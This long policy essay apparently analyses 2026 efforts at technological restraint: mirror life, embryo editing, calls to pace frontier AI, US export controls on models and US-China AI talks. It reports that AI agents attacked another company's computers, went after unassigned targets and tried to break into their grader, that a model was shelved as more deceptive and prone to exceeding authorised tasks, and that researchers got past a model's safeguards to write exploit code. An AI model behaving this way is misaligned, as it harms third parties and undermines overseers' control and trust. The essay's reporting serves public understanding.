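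The hard part is deciding where research should stop. Hardly anyone wants to ban mirror versions of single molecules, which last longer in the body and could make good drugs. The WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) reports that some scientists would draw the line at a mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins. A mirror ribosome would be harmless by itself, but it would bring a laboratory much closer to making a living mirror cell.

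Stopping that early would limit how many laboratories could make a mirror cell, and so how many would have to refrain from making one. But researchers would give up some harmless and possibly valuable work, and they do not all agree that the trade-off is worthwhile.

### Was there anything to give up?

The Mechanize founders would say that these bans have lasted because the payoff was small or slow. The 1974 moratorium gives this argument some support. It delayed most researchers by about seven months. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. In 1978, its scientists helped make human insulin in bacteria, and the NIH began relaxing its rules. Reassuring safety evidence emerged at about the same time, so the dates alone don't establish whether money or evidence mattered more.

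Countries have no reason to fear falling behind on embryo editing, because a government would wait decades for any advantage from it. If American clinics edited every IVF baby from 2030 onwards and IVF still accounted for 2.6 per cent of births, edited people would make up only about 0.6 per cent of the working-age population in 2060.

The medical benefit is small as well, because most couples at risk of passing on a serious disease can screen their embryos and implant a healthy one. Undark cites an estimate that fewer than a dozen American births a year involve parents who would pass one of 19 single-gene disorders to every embryo. At a hypothetical price of $100,000 each, that market would be worth less than $1.2 million a year. The need is greater in sub-Saharan Africa, where perhaps thousands of such couples carry sickle cell disease, but few of them could pay.

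The main commercial opportunity is in enhancement. If the parents of the roughly 96,000 American IVF babies born each year all paid the same price, about $100,000, for a cleverer or healthier child, the market would be worth $9.6 billion a year. Companies would be paid at the time of treatment, long before anyone knew how the child turned out. Tie's first company hoped to build a trillion-dollar business, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Q&A*. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, told Undark that many parents might use the technology reluctantly, because others were using it. Families would then face the same pressure as the firms in the two-firm race.

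But nobody can yet sell gene editing that raises intelligence. Intelligence depends on a great many genes as well as on upbringing, and experts doubt that editing would do much for it. The bans have held while the incentives to break them were small benefits and the hope of a large one, but they have not yet been tested against a large benefit that editing can deliver.

Moral objections may also keep demand low, as they may have done for cloning. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey of 20 countries, majorities in every country approved of gene editing to treat a serious condition a baby would have at birth, but majorities in 16 called research on gene editing a misuse of technology.

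### The test applied

| | DNA experiments, 1974–75 | Cambridge, 1976–77 | Cloning and embryo editing | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alternative open?** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Question taken up for those affected?** | By scientists, whom the public had not chosen | Yes, by an elected council | Yes, by many national governments | Partly, by scientists and advisory bodies |
| **Reasons about the overall outcome?** | Yes, about safety | Yes, about public health | Yes, about safety and human dignity | Yes, about catastrophe |
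| **Did events follow?** | Yes | Yes | Yes, with one known exception | So far |
| **Did it hold?** | Yes, for a few months | Yes | So far, against modest temptation | Hardly tested |

Cambridge produced the clearest result, but its decision applied to only one city, and Harvard could have built its laboratory elsewhere. The 1974 moratorium applied much more widely, though it had a much weaker mandate.

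The restraint on human cloning comes closest to a civilisational decision. Lawmakers in dozens of countries took up the same question, gave similar reasons and wanted the same result everywhere, though no world body settled it. The number of nuclear states, by contrast, resulted from each government deciding only about its own weapons.

It is harder to tell whether people have rejected cloning and embryo editing on principle, because both are still dangerous. Someone who thinks it wrong to design a child and someone who only fears a botched edit can vote for the same ban. If researchers learn to edit every cell of an embryo reliably, the second person will no longer have a reason to support the ban. In the United States, the ban lapses unless Congress renews it every year.

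## AI companies: the race and the 2026 call to slow it

Unlike the companies that hope to edit embryos, AI companies already have a large benefit to sell, and they compete hard to improve it. In September 2026 the heads of several of these companies said publicly that the industry was moving too fast. Molecular biologists had similarly asked one another to pause in 1974, but with far less money at stake.

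### Money and belief

By August 2026 the big technology companies had made $1 trillion in capital investments since the AI boom began, according to the economics writer Grace Blakeley (2026) in *We didn't choose AI. Capital did*. Almost all of it went on data centres, their chips, and the energy systems that power and cool them. Few universities or governments can spend on that scale. Companies produced over 90 per cent of the notable frontier models of 2025, according to Stanford University's annual AI Index (2026).

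Customers pay for the results. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was bringing in revenue at a rate of about $50 billion a year at the end of November, Fortune reported. But in the third quarter it took in $10 billion and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web, so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. Anthropic is doing better. Blakeley wrote in early August that neither company had made a profit, but six weeks later Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, credited Anthropic with two profitable quarters in a row. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

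OpenAI reports 1.2 billion weekly users across its products, and Alphabet reports more than a billion monthly users for Google's Gemini app.

A company can lose money for years and still be chasing profit, so OpenAI's losses don't show that something other than profit drives the race. Suppose investors put in $1 trillion for a one in ten chance of owning a business worth $15 trillion. On average they get back $1.5 trillion, so the investment is worth making. If the chance is only one in a hundred, they get back $150 billion on average and should not invest. The size of the incentive therefore depends on what investors believe about AI, which a company's accounts don't show.

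The founders of the leading companies believed in general AI before there was a market for it. DeepMind's founders set out to build it in 2010, when few researchers took the goal seriously, and OpenAI began as a non-profit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that he trained as a biologist and joined the field in 2014 because he thought AI would speed up the search for cures. He soon came to fear the technology too, and wondered whether to work on it. He decided that a careful company could lower the total risk by setting an example for others, and he still thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Many physicists joined the Manhattan Project for a similar reason.

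A few executives also have unusual freedom to take large risks. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so other shareholders cannot overrule him. He told the Access podcast in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw a greater risk in building too slowly. A manager who answered to ordinary shareholders might well have weighed those risks differently. Market incentives explain why the race continues better than they explain why it started or why it is so expensive.

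### Whether capital chose AI

Blakeley goes further and concludes that "capital" planned the boom. In her view, a few monopolistic corporations control investment and can ignore short-run profit while they pursue long-run wealth and power. She disputes the idea that money flows into AI because a free market has found the most profitable use for it. Amazon lost money for years because its investors were betting on a future monopoly. The trillion dollars could have paid for renewable energy, new drugs or housing, and the public had no say.

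She also points out that the companies finance each other. The chipmaker Nvidia and the software company Oracle support OpenAI while it loses money, because their own profits depend on its success. She expects the bubble to burst and the largest companies to buy up what is left.

Blakeley is right that a very small number of people directed the money. Her claim that the boom was planned is harder to defend, even on her own evidence. She says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot face too much competition from each other and from cheap Chinese models for any company to win the monopoly its investors want. If the companies are spoiling each other's plans, they are not carrying out a shared one. The boom looks more like the spread of nuclear weapons, where nobody decided how many there would be in total.

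The obvious reply to Blakeley is that over a billion people chose to use the products. The order of events gives this reply some support, because investors were partly following the users. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free research preview in November 2022, it had 100 million weekly users within a year, and most of the large-scale spending on data centres came afterwards.

But those users made the same kind of choice as Ithaca's travellers. Each wanted help with an email or some homework, and none was deciding what to do with a trillion dollars. Most also pay nothing, so their use shows that they like the product when it is free, but shows little about what they would give up to have it. The popularity of AI tools is good evidence that many people welcome them, but poor evidence that people want companies to build superintelligence, which nobody has offered them as a separate option.

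### The pause of 2023 that did not happen

The first prominent attempt to stop the race came in March 2023, a week after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. The letter said that decisions about such systems "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders".

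No leading company announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Musk was setting up his own AI company, xAI, at the time. In April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he did not present this as compliance. Such appeals are hard to judge because outsiders cannot distinguish a company observing a moratorium from one that is simply between models.

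In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) says that slowing down made little sense in 2023. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so he thinks studying them would have taught little about controlling dangerous ones. He compares it to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology.

That may be fair for laboratory research. But the 2023 letter also called for companies and governments to use the pause to set up shared safety rules, outside audits and regulators, and none of that work required a dangerous model. Three years later, more than a thousand AI company employees complained that the world still lacked the tools to slow AI down deliberately.

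### From April to September 2026

In April, Katja Grace (2026) asked in *An easy coordination problem?* why everyone thought coordination was so hard. The people supposedly trapped in the race included Altman, Musk, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. All four said AI could be a huge danger to humanity. Grace wondered what stopped them from talking to each other and agreeing to hold back.

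Part of the answer is that no company wanted to slow down first. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that AI's leaders increasingly agreed they might soon need to slow down, but that no laboratory could risk doing so alone. They faced the same problem as the two firms in the game described at the start, but with more firms involved.

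The alarm grew because AI had begun to speed up its own development. Anthropic had already asked the leading laboratories, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). It was worried about recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems can design and build their own successors.

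A total of 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July. They wrote that companies and countries were under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop mechanisms for pacing it. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to start designing these mechanisms without waiting for the government.

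The same month, a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) attacked the computers of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to Amodei, they attacked targets nobody had assigned them and tried to break into the program that was grading their work. The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

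On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X, in a post that had 104 million views by the next day, according to *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026). *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that Coxon wanted more coordination across the industry and did not think companies should settle safety questions in private.

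Companies usually play down such departures, but Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science (the work of making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Stanciuc (2026) reported the exchange in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger put the risk of extinction within ten years above 10 per cent. He still stayed in his job, as nearly all of Joseph Rotblat's colleagues had stayed at Los Alamos.

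### What Amodei asked for

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* four days after Coxon resigned. Companies, he wrote, "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. He did not want them to stop training models. They should take long enough over each one to make it safe, and outsiders should confirm that they had done so. He thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. His plan had three steps:

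1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company would give a team of outsiders the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately, whatever others did.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warned that some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
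3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify them.

The first step was meant to make the others possible. Two firms that face the same choice every year can both hold back only if each would notice the other cheating. Evaluators inside a company could see models during training, talk to staff and report when the company broke a promise. Outside testers usually see a model only when it is nearly finished, which is too late to tell whether the company built it at the agreed pace. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

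The second step is legally difficult because competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to improve their products more slowly. In 1969 the American government sued the big car makers for conspiring to delay equipment to reduce exhaust pollution. AI companies would be delaying their products to protect the public, but a court would have only their word for that motive. The companies asked for an exemption from competition law. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called that request "a ruse" and proposed ways to structure safety talks in the meantime.

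### Agreement from rivals, refusal from the president

Grace's four executives more or less agreed within hours. Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would bring in evaluators too. Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns xAI, replied "Dario is right", according to Grech's *Dario Is Right* (2026). Hassabis supported the call more cautiously, according to AI researcher Ben Goertzel's *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026).

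Altman was the most willing to accept a disadvantage. He wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" and that the companies would need the government's help with international coordination.

President Donald Trump rejected the call for a slowdown. At his golf resort in Ireland, he told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. On 14 September, he wrote on social media that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "SICK conspiracy". *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (Boak, 2026) contrasts this with the executives' warnings. Goertzel reports that officials in Beijing also denounced the proposal, calling it fearmongering from a "Cold War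 playbook".

According to Grech, neither Altman nor Musk had publicly defended the plan against Trump by 17 September. The White House later moved slightly toward the plan with its Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic had signed by mid-October. In the accord, companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. This covered the first of Amodei's steps but did not address the pace of development.

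This partly answers Grace's question. The executives could easily agree in public that someone should slow the race, but they had no agreed limit, no lawful way to adopt one, and no leverage over competitors who had not joined, including the Chinese ones.

### Whether the call was meant to work

Many critics doubted the executives' motives. Goertzel's title calls the slowdown "precalculatedly abortive", meaning it was always going to fail. His argument is less crude. He thinks Amodei is sincerely worried, but that people tell themselves flattering stories about their motives, and that worry and self-interest are thoroughly mixed in this case.

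The wording of Amodei's promise to slow down if everyone else does cannot settle whether he meant it. Suspicion is reasonable because others are unlikely to slow down, so Anthropic can look responsible with little prospect of having to act. Rod Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, regards existential risk as marketing for Anthropic. But an honest company in a collective action problem would make the same promise.

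Trent also says that the word "frontier" "functions like a moat", a barrier that protects a leading company from its competitors. Whether a limit would protect the leader depends on which companies it slows. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead of a rival. If a rule halves only the leader's speed, after a year Anthropic has made six months' progress and the rival twelve, so they are level. If the rule halves everyone's speed, Anthropic keeps its lead. Amodei favours the second kind of rule, since he says that coordinated pacing would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He may need to offer that to get companies to agree, but it means the plan would suit whichever company is ahead.

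Karpf grants that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes, but says he "is not worried enough to delay going public." He also objects that the proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them when they become inconvenient. At the time, Anthropic was preparing to sell its shares and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion, half of what Mechanize says the world's workers earn.

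Karpf also attacks the evaluators, on whom the whole plan depends. Bank supervision works because the government requires it and supervisors can impose ruinous fines. Evaluators invited by a company have no such backing. He notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of what the Anthropic employees beside them earn, they will eventually apply for jobs there, and if they earn the same, someone with a stake in the company is probably paying them. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the energy company Enron before it collapsed in 2001.

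Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each now expect to invest at least $1 billion in the scheme over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Together that is at least $400 million a year, enough to pay a thousand evaluators $400,000 each if all of it went on salaries. But the money comes from the company under inspection and from a consultancy that earns fees by helping businesses adopt AI. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding evaluators and that there are no standards for what they may see.

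METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, has the strongest claim to independence among the evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was getting employee-like access and would publish its results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six people received this access, but that Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

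An early result came on 5 November, and it supports both sides of the dispute. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. Outsiders therefore have to take much of the reasoning on trust. But METR could share its main conclusions about risk, which were embarrassing for a company whose chief executive had just called for a slowdown, and disclose that Anthropic had cut the evidence. METR could inform the public against Anthropic's short-term interest, which Arthur Andersen never did for Enron's investors, but it could not make Anthropic act on its findings.

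### What had slowed by December

METR estimated that Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR thought AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the increase, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

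News reports such as ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) presented this as a contradiction. The contrast is real, but METR was examining the company as it stood in October, a month after the essay. Developers plan and train models over many months, so the finding shows the pace of development before the call could have had much effect.

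METR published a wider measurement on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR tracks a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model can complete half the time. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour. By November 2026 the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

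These tasks mostly have answers that a computer can check. Models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. If choosing what to research next needs the same kind of judgement, AI might not speed up its own development indefinitely, even if nobody decided to slow it down.

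Two companies did delay their plans. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, Reuters reported on 28 September. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised.

This is the clearest case of a leading company giving up a release on safety grounds after the call, but it is much weaker evidence that the call was the reason. OpenAI already had reason enough to be careful because its own agents had attacked another company in July, and customers are unlikely to want a deceptive agent that exceeds its instructions. The public also waited only perhaps a month longer for a new model, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Shelving a release does not stop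 a company from using what it has learned to build the next one.

Anthropic's delay is more directly connected to the call. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security around it. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also now waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research that would improve later ones.

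At METR's doubling rate, a time horizon grows by nearly half in two months. If Anthropic releases its next model two months late, it will give up a meaningful part of its lead, at least for a while. That single postponement would also delay later advances by two months, but progress could then continue as quickly as before.

The waiting period applies to every model, but its effect is small compared with the acceleration it is meant to restrain. If a company that used to need eight months to build each generation now needs four, a two-week halt to all work would raise that to about four and a half months. The company would still be moving nearly 1.8 times as fast as before. In practice, work would not stop completely, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait.

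The call led to new inspections and probably to one postponement of about two months. No measurement shows the industry as a whole slowing. A fair test would need figures from well into 2027, and even then a slowdown could have another cause, such as a shortage of chips or money.

### An appeal without a body behind it

The answer to the first of the five questions is yes, because OpenAI and Anthropic each held back for a month or two and survived. It is less certain that a leading company could hold back for a year. But nobody forced Anthropic to keep its November schedule, and nothing terrible happened when it didn't.

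The call does badly on the second question. It consisted of an essay and some social media posts, and no institution took up the matter on behalf of the people affected. The 1,171 employees understood this difficulty, which is why they addressed their statement to a government. Asilomar was also a meeting of insiders, but its participants at least debated the options and agreed on common rules.

Reasons about the overall outcome clearly played a part. Amodei wrote about catastrophe and the time societies need to deliberate, and also about protecting commercial advantage. The test requires only that reasons about the overall outcome contribute, so this mix of reasons meets it.

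Only part of this has happened. Anthropic let the evaluators in, but the executives never set a common speed, so the industry had no rule to obey or break. The fifth question has no proper answer yet for the same reason. Anthropic has kept to its delay so far, but the delay ends in January under the company's own timetable.

Amodei defends the companies' voluntary steps with a theory he calls the "Race to the Top". When researchers choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This cleverly uses competition for researchers to counter the pressure of competition for customers, and it may well spread practices that are cheap to copy, such as publishing safety research.

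A race to the top is less likely to get other companies to slow down, because a company that slows down loses its position. Amodei admits that the method works better for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up everyone else. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic is therefore racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and that both races lead others to follow. He would be more willing to accept this trade-off if he thought Anthropic's standards were high enough.

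By the end of November Amodei no longer relied only on leading by example. He wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, since "all it takes is the defection of one company". He asked for a law that would let the American government block the release, or even the training, of a dangerous model, and would moderate the speed of the whole industry.

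## Governments: controls on advanced AI and talks between the US and China

A government can make every AI company in its country follow the same rule, which the companies could not do themselves. The United States began to use this power in June 2026. It blocked two models made by Amodei's company before he asked for a law that would let it block dangerous ones, and it did so without such a law. Later in the year it also talked to China about AI. So far the controls and the talks have dealt mostly with who may use AI and how, and hardly at all with whether anyone should build more powerful systems.

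### The June order and the recall of two models

The Trump administration took office promising to keep out of the AI industry's way (Axios *AI+ Government*, June). It changed course after Anthropic announced in April that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directing officials to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency would then decide which models counted as "covered frontier models".

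Officials also had to design a "voluntary framework" for developers of these models. Under it, a developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners. The order expressly does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

A week later Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls, which normally keep sensitive goods from leaving the country. It barred all foreign nationals from using either version, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic could not check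 its users' nationalities in real time, so it shut both versions off for everyone.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could bypass Fable's safeguards. They had got the model to find several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company argued that applying this standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases. It later tested eight other models, some of them much weaker, and found that all of them could produce the same code. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but the government has not published any evidence against it.

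The controls lasted 18 days. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocked harmless requests more often. It promised the government earlier access to important new models, and staff and computing power to test them. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

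At the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to only about 20 companies, all of which the government had approved, as Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported. OpenAI argued in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them. On 8 July, the administration cleared a broad launch.

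### A licence without published rules

In *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Adam Conner called the result a "de facto" licensing system. He had made the case at length in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. He argued that the government's steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does, because the government now sets the standard, chooses the early users and decides when the public gets access. The Center for American Progress usually opposes Trump, but people elsewhere in politics agree. A writer at the Foundation for American Innovation had predicted an involuntary licensing system when Trump signed the order, and thought events in June had proved the prediction correct (*What Should Be Done*, 2026).

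Lawyers writing for Just Security pointed out that the president could not lawfully create a licensing system without authority from Congress. This is a good reason to doubt that the order could create one, but the Commerce Department used export controls instead. A company that has watched a rival lose its newest product for nearly three weeks may also ask for permission when the law doesn't require it. Suppose launching without asking would earn a company an extra $100 million but carry a 20 per cent risk of a recall costing $1 billion. The expected loss is $200 million, more than the extra earnings, so the company asks first. If it put the risk at 5 per cent, the expected loss would be $50 million and it would launch.

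Unlike an ordinary licence, this one has no published conditions. The administration finished the framework around the start of August and kept it secret. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for the documents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reported that in late October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, including a seven-page text of the framework dated 31 July. The government refused despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. According to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026), officials showed the rules to some large companies but largely left out developers of open-source models.

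The government has good reasons to keep some of this secret. A developer that knew the hacking tests could train a model to do badly on them, and attackers could learn what the government fears most. Neither reason explains why the public can't know which law authorises the framework or who the trusted partners are. Conner imagines a president giving one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and denying it to the other. He offers no evidence that anything like this has happened, and he accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but he argues that outsiders couldn't tell a legitimate decision from an abuse.

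### Controlling a release is not the same as controlling what gets built

The June controls applied to finished models. They did not stop Anthropic or OpenAI from training their next models, although barring Anthropic's foreign employees from its best model may have slowed some of the company's research.

In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize) argues that a government serious about restraining AI would have to act before a model is trained. He reasons that a model is much easier to run than to make. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but a few chips can run it. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. If a company made a catastrophically dangerous model and then deleted it, no other government could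 be sure that no copies remained.

Barnett sketches the system that states would need. They would ban training runs above a certain amount of computing power and gather large groups of chips into monitored data centres. They would also track new chips from the factory, restrict research that would make the limit useless, and inspect each other. People could keep using existing models, so restraint would require giving up much less.

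He then lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to do this, and classes five as almost impossible to reverse. Three of these involve somebody making or releasing a dangerous model. The other two are new approaches to AI and better algorithms, which are hard to reverse because nobody can make researchers forget a discovery. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between three and 60 every year. At the slower rate, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need only 100 in a little over six years, and at the faster rate this would take less than two. Inspectors would then have to look for hardware that fits in a small office.

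He thinks political obstacles are easier to reverse. Companies can lose their influence, and a state that refuses inspections can change its mind, as the Soviet Union did when it let Americans monitor nuclear sites. But a country whose economy has come to depend on ever-better AI would find it hard to stop.

Nobody knows where the points of no return are, so Barnett advises governments to prepare early. They could require chips to report their location, keep chip production concentrated in a few places, develop monitors that can tell training from ordinary use, and exchange information with rivals. But if nobody can identify the points of no return, officials can always claim that one is close, and a government that can track every powerful chip might abuse that power. Still, governments that start tracking chips early can stop if the danger turns out to be small, but if they wait, they may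 be unable to find the chips later. The American framework lets officials see new models earlier, which Barnett also recommends, but it does not limit training.

### What Washington and Beijing said

A limit on training would also have to cover other countries, above all China. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and the public has three descriptions of the result:

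- **Trump** said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary. He gave no details.
- **China's official account** said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).
- **Scott Bessent**, the US treasury secretary, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

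Bessent's version would go further than the agreement between Joe Biden and Xi in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But without a text, the two sides may disagree about what counts as human involvement in a military decision. An officer who approves every strike is involved, and so, arguably, is one who switches on a swarm of drones and leaves it unsupervised. The rival plans for atomic energy in 1946 failed, but they were written down, so each government knew exactly what it was rejecting.

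The incident channel may be the most useful result. If a group of American AI agents attacked computers in China, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the Chinese government would urgently need to know whether anyone had ordered the attack. None of the three accounts mentions a limit on building more powerful AI.

### When a joint pause would hold

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model to argue that a moratorium could be in the interest of both states in an AI race. Many people assume such a limit is impossible because each state would do better by racing. Two of the paper's seven authors, including Aguirre, belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium.

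In the model, a frontrunner and a laggard each choose to race or to pause. A state that pauses takes every precaution, so if it still reaches superintelligence first, nothing goes wrong. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it does, there is a 15 per cent chance that it loses control, which harms both states equally. The result depends on four quantities:

- **The lead** is how far the frontrunner is ahead. Racing is worth an extra 0.15 on the same scale.
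- **The winner's advantage, W**, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, so the loser gets nothing if W is 1.
- **The cost of losing control, C**, uses the same units. If C is 2, a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good.
- **Uncertainty, σ**, determines how reliably the state that is ahead wins. When σ is small, even a slight lead is nearly decisive.

Take two equally advanced states, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1. If both make the same choice, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning, so a joint pause is worth 0.50 to each. A state that races while the other pauses raises its chance to 82 per cent. If C is 1, racing is then worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15), or 0.57, and the pause collapses. If C is 2, it is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.30), or 0.45, and neither state gains by breaking the pause. With C at 2, the full set of payoffs is as follows, with State A's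 first:

| | State B pauses | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| **State A pauses** | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.06, 0.45 |
| **State A races** | 0.45, −0.06 | 0.13, 0.13 |

This is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. As with the two firms when the lone racer gained less, a joint pause and a joint race are both stable, and trust decides between them. Roussel and his colleagues also give a formula for the point at which a state stops wanting to break a joint pause:

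C ≥ (W ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × q − 1

Here q is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice. For the two equal states, the pause holds once C reaches 1.59. If the winner's advantage falls to 0.7, C needs to reach only 0.81, because there is less to gain by winning. If σ rises to 0.2 instead, C needs to reach only 0.76, because racing raises a state's chance of winning only to 68 per cent. With the original figures, C would have to reach about 8.9 to make a state pause even when its rival races.

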